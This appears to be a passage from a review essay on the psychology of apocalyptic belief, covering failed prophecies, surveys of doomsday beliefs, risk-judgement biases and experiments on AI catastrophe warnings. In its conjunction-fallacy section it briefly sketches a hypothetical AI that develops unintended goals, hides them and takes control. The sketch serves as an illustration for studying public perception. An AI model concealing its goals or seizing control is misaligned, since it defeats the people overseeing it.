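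Kelly has an answer to Gulyas. The 1956 book faulted William Miller's followers for keeping faith in his prediction of Christ's return, and did not expect them to give up Christianity. By the same standard, only continued belief in Martin's flood should count as keeping faith, and an interest in UFOs should not. This describes the book fairly, but Gulyas makes an important point about evidence. The failed flood was a reason to doubt both the date and its source, the messages Martin said she received from space. She and the Laugheads dropped the prediction but went on trusting such messages, some of them from other mediums. In May 1955 the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer on a different psychic's word.

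### Do groups outlive their prophecies?

Later researchers studied other groups and found little of the recruiting that Festinger had predicted. Kelly lists four such studies. Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989) found that failed predictions hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses, and Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i sect smaller and less enthusiastic. In the earliest study, Hardyck and Braden (1962) examined a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 people entered fallout shelters on July 4 and stayed for 42 days.

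Kelly correctly cites the shelter group as a failure to replicate the 1956 book, but its members kept their faith. Melton (1985) retells the study in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*. When the members came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they answered together that they had. They then reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had actually predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. They made no extra effort to recruit, although the reporters watching them would have given them an audience.

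Melton, a historian of American religion, urged colleagues to discard the recruiting thesis forty years before Kelly, and pointed out that Martin's group sought press attention before the flood date as well as after. His claim that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails" also became influential. He meant that members rarely see a failure. They decide that the event took place on a spiritual level, where no one can check it, and they gather to pray and encourage one another. Miller's followers are his leading example. When Christ did not return in 1844, Miller wrote, "I confess my error", but most of the estimated 50,000 Millerites would not go so far. One of them, Hiram Edson, proposed that Christ had moved on the appointed day from one part of a heavenly sanctuary to another. Those who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists.

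Some of Melton's cases also show people responding to evidence. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child. She showed signs of pregnancy, which then disappeared, and she died soon afterward. Her follower George Turner explained that the child had gone straight to heaven, and most of the movement stayed. No one could test that explanation, but anyone could check his next prediction, that the child would return in 1820. When the child did not appear, Turner lost his credibility, and believers turned to a rival who set no date.

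The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the literature in 1999 and agreed that many groups survive, but warned against relying on Martin's case. A companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025), argues that this consensus suffers from survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted because the others have disappeared from view. Suppose 100 groups announce a date, and when it passes, 80 fall apart and 20 carry on. A scholar who looks for cases a generation later will easily find the 20, which still have members and newsletters, but may hear of only 5 of the 80. In that sample, four groups in five survived, although the true figure is one in five.

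Kelly argues that even the biased set of published cases shows that groups most often end after a failed prophecy. Of five groups that Melton presented as survivors, two had fallen apart at once, another had lost many of its members, and no one can verify what became of a fourth. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said that it no longer existed. Kelly also finds that groups are less likely to end when the failed prophecy was based on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it was based on a leader's private revelations or psychic powers. One plausible reason is that people who lose faith in one interpretation of the Bible can try another together, while Martin's followers had little to rely on except Martin.

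The survival of a group is a poor measure of how its members treat evidence, because people may keep believing after they leave or stay for the company after they stop believing. The sect that Balch and colleagues followed for fifteen years shows how much membership and belief can differ. Its leader, a Montana chiropractor named Leland Jensen, and his deputy, Neal Chase, announced twenty dates between them for Armageddon or for smaller disasters leading up to it. The first was April 29, 1980, when members waited in fallout shelters for a nuclear war. The branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded afterward, but new ones formed elsewhere, and in 1994 the sect still had more than sixty members.

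Balch and colleagues report that the two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they sent out more press releases and urged members to recruit. They said that the event had been spiritual, that they had miscalculated, or that God had granted a reprieve. After repeated failures Chase still boasted of "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members generally did not behave this way. They began to hedge the predictions years before the leaders did, and over time they learned to shrug the dates off and get on with their lives while still professing loyalty to Jensen. By 1986 the shelters were gone. Members had largely stopped preparing for dates that their leaders still announced, a change that a researcher would miss by only counting members.

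These studies suggest that many committed believers notice when a prophecy fails and act on it, even when they don't say so, and that leaders with a reputation to protect are the most likely to explain the failure away. The studies can't show how outsiders judge an apocalyptic argument when they first hear it, because the fieldwork began with people who already accepted it. Most people who heard Martin or Jensen and walked away left no record. The studies also don't establish whether members joined because of the apocalyptic story, for friendship, or because they already believed in things like spirits and flying saucers, as many of Martin's followers did.

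### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Most people who expect the world to end never join a sect, and psychologists have only recently studied their beliefs in detail. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis for the main survey before collecting the data. The survey covered Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

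Nearly a third of those surveyed expected the world to end within their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people understand the end of the world as human extinction, and others as the physical destruction of the Earth, the collapse of civilization, or its transformation, perhaps into a utopia. The figure therefore combines people who expect a catastrophe with people who expect something closer to a millenarian golden age.

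The 25-item questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants then rated the risk's severity and how much of it they could tolerate, and reported whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), examples of such action included spending 10 percent of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

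| Dimension | What it measures | Links with responses to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| Human causation | Whether people will bring it about | Higher perceived risk |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | More support for extreme action |
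| Emotional valence | Whether it will be good or bad in the end | If good, more tolerance of risk and more support for extreme action |

People who thought the end was near were more willing to support costly measures, contrary to the common assumption that such people stop caring about the future. Accounts of the study differ slightly on human causation. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* says that people who believed the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived greater risk and supported more extreme action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, links support for extreme action to the belief that the end is near, but links belief in human causation only to perceived risk. People who believed in divine causation were less supportive of action, presumably because they saw little a government could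 do about God's decision. O'Leary worried that people would give up if they thought disaster was inevitable. The survey fits that worry better for belief in an end that God controls than for belief that the end is near.

The last row of the table puzzled the researchers because people who think the end will be good might be expected not to try to prevent it. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. One possible explanation is that measures such as martial law and the overthrow of the government appeal to people who want the present order overturned, whether or not they worry about the risk in question.

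Religious groups differed most over God's role. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on divine causation and were more likely to see the end as good, while nonreligious people scored lowest on both divine causation and how close they thought the end was. But in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says everyone agreed that humans play an important role in the fate of the species. A secular warning that people are building something dangerous therefore relies on an idea familiar to all six groups, though its audiences may disagree about whether people can prevent the outcome.

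StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 percent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The first figure means that if you guessed each participant's severity rating using these beliefs, your total squared error would be about 15 percent lower than if you guessed the average for everyone. This is a respectable result for a survey of attitudes, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. StudyFinds also reports that political conservatism explained less than 6 percent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. That figure is about where the beliefs come from, so comparing it with the 15 percent doesn't show that they predict attitudes to risk better than politics does.

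Part of the connection may also hold almost by definition. Someone who expects humans to end the world soon has to think that at least one human-made danger is severe, and four of the five categories consist largely of such dangers. The influence could also run the other way, if people who read a lot about nuclear weapons or climate change conclude that the end is near. Petrova notes that the team controlled for traits such as neuroticism and conservatism, but a survey that measures beliefs and attitudes at one time can't show which came first.

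*The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs, attitudes, and behaviors* found in six studies that people's general beliefs about the world correlated with how threatening they thought a pandemic was. But when the researchers tried to change those general beliefs experimentally, people's perception of the threat did not change. The manipulations may have been too weak to shift long-held beliefs. Still, the result shows that even when a worldview reliably correlates with a perceived threat, a message that appeals to the worldview will not necessarily change the perception.

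The survey provides even less evidence about AI in particular. AI was in the technological category, together with disinformation. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime see risks "like climate change, pandemics or AI" as more severe, but these were examples, and neither the universities' statements nor Petrova's account gives a separate result for technological risk. If participants were assigned evenly across categories, only about 280 answered questions about technological risk, and they were divided among six religious groups. The link between how close people think the end is and how much risk they perceive could be stronger or weaker for AI than for a debt crisis.

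Participants in the survey also responded to a kind of risk without seeing an argument for or against it. If people who expect the end soon rate AI as a severe risk, they might accept any alarming story, or they might have thought about the evidence and found it worrying. Their ratings would be the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give strong and weak versions of an argument to people with different beliefs about the end, and see who noticed the difference.

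## How do nearness, abruptness and total change each affect judged risk?

Nearness, abruptness and total change can each make people believe too much or too little, depending on which mental habit they trigger. Psychologists have mostly studied these habits one at a time, in judgments about diseases, number series and floods. "Judged risk" also covers several things that don't always change together: how probable people think an event is, how bad they think it would be, how much it worries them, and how much they want others to do about it.

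### Nearness

Most people place human extinction far in the future, if they expect it at all. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions two surveys in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to die out, and most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) mentions another survey, in which only 3.1 percent of participants expected extinction within a century. (The third of Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime have a wider range of events in mind.) A warning of extinction "within ten years" therefore puts it much sooner than most listeners would have expected.

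According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Participants described moving into a new apartment as "starting a new life" when they imagined doing it next year, but as packing and carrying boxes when they imagined doing it tomorrow. If a danger is easier to picture when it is near, it should also feel more threatening.

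In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) tried to produce this effect by changing a single phrase. They gave 46 undergraduates an article about mononucleosis, a viral infection spread by kissing. Half read about things that happen "every day" and half about things that happen "every year". On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group put their own risk at 22 on average, and the second group at about 5. In another experiment, 64 students read about radiation from cell phones, and the averages were 68 and 26. Those who read "every year" also thought they were much safer than the average student, whose risk they put at 45, while those who read "every day" saw almost no difference between themselves and others.

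A third experiment, with 153 students and an article about heart disease, added a hopeful version. When the article described people succumbing to the disease, "every day" again produced higher estimates of personal risk than "every year", 56 against 42. When it described people averting the disease, "every day" produced lower estimates, 34 against 42. The results were similar when the article used "tomorrow" or "a year from now", although participants were estimating their lifetime risk, which should hardly depend on either date. If Chandran and Menon are right about the cause, nearness strengthens a message's effect whether the message is about harm or about avoiding it. A promise that AI will cure most diseases within five years could then make people feel safer, and a warning about the same period could frighten them.

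One problem with these experiments is that the articles gave no figures and said only that a significant number of people were affected. Chandran and Menon left the figures out to isolate the effect of time, but a significant number every day adds up to far more people than a significant number every year. A student who read "every day" could therefore reasonably infer a higher risk. The same inference explains the reversal, since the hopeful article implied that many more people escape the disease when it said "every day" than when it said "every year".

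*How to make a risk seem riskier* avoids this problem because it compares 100 cancer deaths every day with 36,500 every year, which is the same rate. The 48 participants thought the yearly figure described the greater risk, the opposite of what construal level theory predicts. The result fits the ratio bias, a tendency to respond to the size of a number and neglect what it is measured against. Later experiments have had mixed results. Several found that daily wording raised perceived risk, for threats including smoking and viruses. In a more recent comparison using heart disease, daily wording worked better in infographics and yearly wording worked better in plain text.

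"Every day" and "every year" describe how often something happens now, which is not quite the same as saying that an event will come soon. "Within ten years" is part of the content of the AI argument, so a researcher testing for bias would have to hold the date fixed and change only how near it feels. For example, "within ten years" and "before a child who is eight today turns eighteen" give the same deadline, but the theory predicts that the second would worry people more.

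Concrete detail could also make a claim less believable. A listener who tries to picture machines taking control in ten years has to imagine particular factories, power stations and armies, and may start to notice obstacles. The listener can accept the vaguer claim that machines will surpass us someday without thinking about any of these. The experiments on daily and yearly wording can't test this, because nobody in them doubted that mononucleosis and heart disease exist.

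### Abruptness and the underestimation of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition and found that their answers were far too low. Timmers and Wagenaar summarize this pattern with a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true yearly growth factor is e<sup>b</sup>, people answer as if it were αe<sup>βb</sup>, where α varies from person to person and β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

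Suppose an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It is growing by a factor of about 2.72 a year, so b is 1, and after five more years it will reach 22,026. A person whose β is 0.20, and whose α is 1 for simplicity, multiplies by e<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22, each year, and so predicts about 400 after five years, less than 2 percent of the right answer. With the β typical for graphs, the prediction would be about 180.

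People do much better when the same process runs downward. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, then 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the right answer after five more years is 3. Among the students who predicted a future value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were close to correct. Many kinds of growth can be restated as declines. For example, rising prices can be described as a fall in the amount of gasoline that a dollar buys. People might therefore understand an AI forecaster better if the forecaster described how quickly the cost of a given task is falling rather than how quickly abilities are rising.

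People also underestimate growth that has already happened, which suggests that their low answers don't just reflect a sensible expectation that growth will stop. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Because those days were over, participants had no reason to allow for a slowdown, but they still underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as happens when someone draws a nearly straight line through a curve.

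Other studies have found the same error. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports large underestimates among 122 participants during the pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news. The underestimates were worst on ordinary scales and at later stages of an epidemic. Predictions came close to the correct values on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

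The error is also fairly easy to reduce. In a second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. These participants described the growth more accurately and were more supportive of social distancing. In a third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final predictions were 173 percent higher than the other half's. Someone told that a measure of AI ability doubles every few months might likewise need to write down the steps before the conclusion stops sounding absurd.

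These findings predict too little belief in abrupt change, but the experiments did not test the kind of growth described in the AI argument. Exponential growth continues a trend, whereas under premise 2 the trend itself could steepen once AI systems do AI research. People who underestimate growth with a constant doubling time would presumably underestimate growth with a shrinking one by even more. The research also doesn't justify extending every rising curve, because Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, and real trends often stop. A listener who has learned about this bias and now distrusts every low forecast could easily end up believing too strongly in abrupt change.

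### Abruptness and the appeal of a story

Past data can't show a break that hasn't happened yet, so people who predict one often tell a story about how it would unfold, as *AI 2027* does. Stories introduce a different error, because people tend to believe them more than they should.

Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that people often break this rule, and called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian undergraduates about disasters in the following year. Some estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate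 was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood, although the first event includes the second.

Experts made this error too. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, judged the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Those who read only about the break gave it an average probability of 0.14 percent. When the break was described as following a Russian invasion of Poland, a second group gave the two events together 0.47 percent, more than three times as much. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for probability.

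The AI argument can be told in either way. Suppose a listener hears a story in five steps: a company automates its research, progress speeds up, one system develops goals that nobody intended, it hides them, and it takes control. Suppose the listener gives each step an 80 percent chance, provided that the earlier ones have happened. (These figures are invented, and a skeptic would choose lower ones.) The probability of the whole story is then

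0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

The broader claim that AI will take control by some route is true whenever the story is true, and it may also be true in some of the 67 percent of cases where the story fails. If AI takes control in 5 percent of those cases, the broader claim has a probability of about 36 percent, about 3 points more than the story. A listener who gives the broader claim 36 percent and the story 50 percent has overrated the story by at least 14 points. This could easily happen, since every step sounded likely and nothing in the story prompted the listener to multiply the steps' probabilities.

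Skeptics can misuse the same arithmetic. Someone who divides the argument into ten steps and gives each one 80 percent arrives at 11 percent, and could get almost any lower number by adding more steps. The result is too low if the earlier steps make the later ones more likely, or if other routes lead to the same end. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people underrate outcomes that can come about in many individually unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. An AI takeover can be described as a machine's plan, in which every step has to succeed, or as the failure of a human plan to keep control, in which a single mistake may be enough. Listeners are likely to overrate the danger when they hear the first description and underrate it when they hear the second.

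It is also debatable how often a higher estimate for the story is a mistake. In the flood and Poland experiments, different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a possibility that the others had overlooked. If so, the error was mainly in the others' low estimates. Similarly, a listener who had never thought of any way for software to gain power could reasonably become more worried after hearing one, as long as they also raised their estimate for the broader claim.

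Other experiments rule out this explanation because the same people answered both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, but 65 percent of the students gave it the higher figure. Some critics think people in such experiments interpret the wording differently than the researchers intended, and small changes to the question did matter a lot. When the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25 percent of participants made the error. When participants also had to first estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 11 percent did.

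This suggests a precaution for anyone who has just heard a detailed AI scenario. They could first estimate how many of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe of any kind, and then how many of those follow the scenario. The first number will include quiet and confusing disasters that would make poor stories.

### Total change and dread

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. Participants also rated qualities of each risk, such as whether people took it voluntarily and whether scientists understood it. In this work and later studies with more hazards, most of these qualities clustered around two factors. Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unknown risk covers hazards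 that seem new, unfamiliar, delayed in their effects or poorly understood.

Participants rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. They thought X-rays, which also involve radiation, were much less dreadful and less risky. Across the 30 hazards, Slovic's team could predict judgments of risk almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality, together with participants' own estimates of how many people each hazard killed. When researchers repeated the survey in 1987 with a larger set of hazards, they got similar results.

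Human extinction caused by AI would score high on almost every item in both factors, so this research predicts that people will see it as very risky. Dread can be reasonable rather than a bias, because a hazard that could kill everyone at once and that nobody can control is worse, other things being equal, than one that kills a few volunteers a year. The ratings also come from hazards whose existence nobody disputed, whereas a listener can dread extinction and still think the argument that AI could cause it is nonsense.

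Strong emotion may also make people pay less attention to probability. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people make risky choices, holds that they give small probabilities too much weight and respond too little to differences in the middle of the range. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that both effects are stronger when the outcome arouses strong feelings. Their participants preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance of winning was small.

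If people weigh probability and value separately, a change in probability should not reverse a preference in this way. Suppose one argument supports a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI and another supports 20 percent. If extinction is so upsetting that any chance of it feels intolerable, both arguments may produce nearly the same alarm, which would be too strong for the weak argument and perhaps too weak for the strong one. In the terms used earlier, this is a loss of discrimination, not an upward level shift. However, Rottenstreich and Hsee studied choices, and someone could treat 1 percent and 20 percent alike when deciding what to do but still distinguish them when asked for a credence.

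### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills almost everyone, and one that kills everyone. He believed that the step from the second to the third was a greater loss than the step from the first to the second, because it also destroys the entire human future. But he thought most people would not see a large difference between the last two. If he was right, people's fear of total change is not always proportional to what they would lose.

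Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain to make a version of this comparison, with 80 percent of humanity dying in the middle outcome. Participants first ranked the three outcomes, and only those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst continued. They then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or the one from 80 percent to 100 percent. Participants were randomly assigned to different versions of the question. The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was worse.

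| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors would go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. Without a prompt to think about the future, they apparently concentrated on the deaths, and a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people already causes most of the deaths that extinction would. The zebra and sterilization versions support this explanation because both involve less immediate human suffering, although the sterilization effect was not statistically significant in the American sample. Oxford students answered much like the general public, with 37 percent choosing extinction in the plain version and 77 percent in the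 version with a happy future.

Someone who shares Parfit's values would conclude from these results that people take too little account of what makes extinction different. Others, who deny that people who will never exist can lose anything, would see no error. The experiments measured how bad participants thought extinction would be, not how likely they thought it was.

The last row suggests that promises of an AI paradise may make warnings of extinction seem more serious when people hear both, because they have more to lose. This would not be a framing bias, since participants who were told that the future would be free of war and sadness had received new information. It becomes a problem if the promise is false, because listeners will then overestimate what extinction would take from them.

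### Probability and priority

Laypeople's estimates of the chance of human extinction are not especially low. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China about extinction in this century. The median estimate was 5 percent in the American sample and 15 percent in the Chinese sample, while a recent survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk had found a median of 6 percent. The American average was 20 percent because a minority gave very large numbers. The lay and expert medians may be close partly by luck, since such answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question.

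The same people wanted a much higher probability of extinction before making it society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent among Americans and 40 percent among Chinese participants. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, below law and order and above transportation. An apocalyptic message usually presents its danger alone, so it may win agreement that would disappear if listeners had to rank that danger against other issues.

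Coleman and colleagues then tried to change the threshold. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The comparison made the scale of extinction easier to grasp, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. But when participants divided limited resources between extinction and current problems such as healthcare, the two groups answered almost identically. Changing people's thresholds evidently does not always change what they want society to do, so a study that measured only one of these could miss an effect of apocalyptic framing or exaggerate its importance.

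### Does fear persuade?

Nearness, dread and total loss can all make a message frightening, and researchers have tested frightening messages much more often than they have tested each feature on its own. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled results from 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Most of the messages concerned health. People who saw a frightening message moved further toward the recommended attitudes, intentions and behavior than people who saw a milder message or none. The average difference was 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw a frightening message scored higher on these outcomes than about 61 percent of people in the comparison groups.

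Frightening messages worked better when they stressed that the danger was severe and likely to affect the audience, and when they explained what people could do about it. Tannenbaum's team found no conditions under which such messages backfired on average. This is strong evidence against the common view that scaring people is useless or makes them give up.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had found in 2011, however, that dire messages about climate change could backfire. They started from the theory that many people need to believe the world is just and people generally get what they deserve. A disaster that will kill innocent children contradicts this belief, and one way to protect the belief is to deny the disaster. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly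 in a just world, the dire ending increased skepticism about global warming and the hopeful ending reduced it. In a second experiment, 45 adults unscrambled sentences that suggested either a just or an unjust world, then watched a dire message. Those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were more skeptical afterward and less willing to reduce their own carbon emissions.

The two findings can be reconciled. Most people who see a frightening message about smoking already accept that smoking is dangerous, so the message only has to make them act. Feinberg and Willer measured whether people believed in the danger, which is closer to the situation of someone hearing about AI catastrophe for the first time. An average can also hide a minority who react in the opposite way. If a message raises belief by 5 points in four-fifths of an audience and lowers it by 10 points in the rest, the average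 still rises by 2 points. But Feinberg and Willer's two experiments had only 142 participants in total, a small sample for a claim about how people respond to dire news, so the meta-analysis deserves more weight on whether fear motivates people in general.

Feinberg and Willer's explanation would apply especially strongly to AI, because extinction by AI lacks the final justice of a religious apocalypse. If the need for justice leads people to deny unjust disasters, secular warnings of extinction should meet more resistance than prophecies that include a last judgment.

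The advice to tell people what they can do is also hard to follow with AI. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether humanity could take any action that would at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction, 92 percent of participants said yes. But on a seven-point scale of who could make a meaningful difference, governments averaged 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. A smoker frightened by a health message can quit, while someone frightened of AI can mostly try to influence people who have more power, and may be tempted to deal with the fear by dismissing the argument as silly.

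The table lists each mechanism and the error it predicts. "Up" means more belief or worry than the content justifies, and "down" means less.

| Feature | Mechanism | What it distorts | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Near events are easier to picture | Worry | Up for warnings, down for hopeful messages |
| Imminence | Concrete pictures reveal obstacles (untested here) | Credence | Down |
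| Discontinuity | People extend exponential growth too slowly | Credence | Down |
| Discontinuity | A detailed story seems likelier than a broader event | Credence | Up for the story |
| Discontinuity | People underrate outcomes with many possible causes | Credence | Down for the broader event |
| Transformation | Uncontrollable and fatal hazards arouse dread | Perceived risk | Up |
| Transformation | Strong emotion blunts attention to probability | Worry and choices | Up for small chances, too little difference between small and large ones |
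| Transformation | People think of the deaths and forget the lost future | Perceived badness | Down, if the future counts |
| Fear in general | Threats motivate people who accept them | Attitudes and action | Up |
| Fear in general | Unjust disasters threaten belief in a just world | Credence | Down for some people |

A warning that AI may suddenly kill everyone within ten years could trigger every mechanism in the table, and none of the theories predicts which would be strongest. The errors can't simply cancel out, because they affect different responses. The same listener could find the warning less credible than the evidence justifies, lose sleep over it, and still rank AI risk below healthcare as a priority.

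## What happens when people are shown warnings and arguments about AI catastrophe?

Warnings about AI catastrophe usually make people more worried about it, at least for the duration of the survey. The effect is small in most experiments, and at one public lecture it was largest among people who knew little about the subject. It is much harder to tell whether apocalyptic framing causes this increase, because in nearly every study the people who got a warning also got facts and arguments that other participants didn't.

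### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in three preregistered online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts, all on one topic: catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. A control group read no headlines.

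The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These shifts are about 6 or 7 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the shift was 0.31 points, or about 3 percent of that distance. The ten-point result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real.

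The "capability" measure is also ambiguous. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But the article's main text reports regression results for the headlines' effect on those two measures only for immediate harms. The main-text results are therefore better evidence that the headlines changed what people thought AI could do than that they changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

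The catastrophic headlines didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third, they raised it by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as evidence against the idea that catastrophic warnings distract individuals from immediate harms, but notes that they might still distract regulators and funders.

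These were emphasis frames, since each group read about different dangers or benefits. Someone who has read five news items about AI and extinction may reasonably infer that informed people take the subject seriously. The small rise in perceived capability could be a sensible response to that information, an effect of the frightening theme, or both.

### A "Doomsday" packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating wording from content. The study was mainly about anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines. The researchers recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 and analyzed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or about the systems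 that recommend films and products. Each explanation had a human-sounding version and a plainer one. Readers of the human-sounding version might be told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plainer one were told that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

A fifth group of 97 people read what the team called the Doomsday packet, unedited excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One article compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures "with the clock ticking". Hou and colleagues included the packet to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views. All participants answered questions before and after reading.

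The team reported the results as Bayes factors, which here measure how much more probable the answers are if the readers' views changed than if they didn't. Readers came away with a worse view of AI's overall impact on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less trust in the effectiveness of safety testing (about 37). On three other measures the evidence favored no change, by factors of about 3 to 7: how responsible users are for harm, how responsible developers are, and whether AI will replace human workers. The remaining results were inconclusive, including the one for loss of human control, the topic closest to the AI risk argument.

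Perhaps the packet made readers more negative about AI in general without changing what they believed about machines escaping control. But there were only 97 readers and the result was inconclusive, so that belief could still have changed. The result for safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and they did not vary which set came first. If people tended to answer the second set more negatively, trust in testing would have seemed to fall regardless of what they had read. Comparing these readers with the other four groups would have revealed the problem, but the team compared them only with their own earlier answers. The result for social impact is more reliable, because it came from a single question and the evidence was far stronger.

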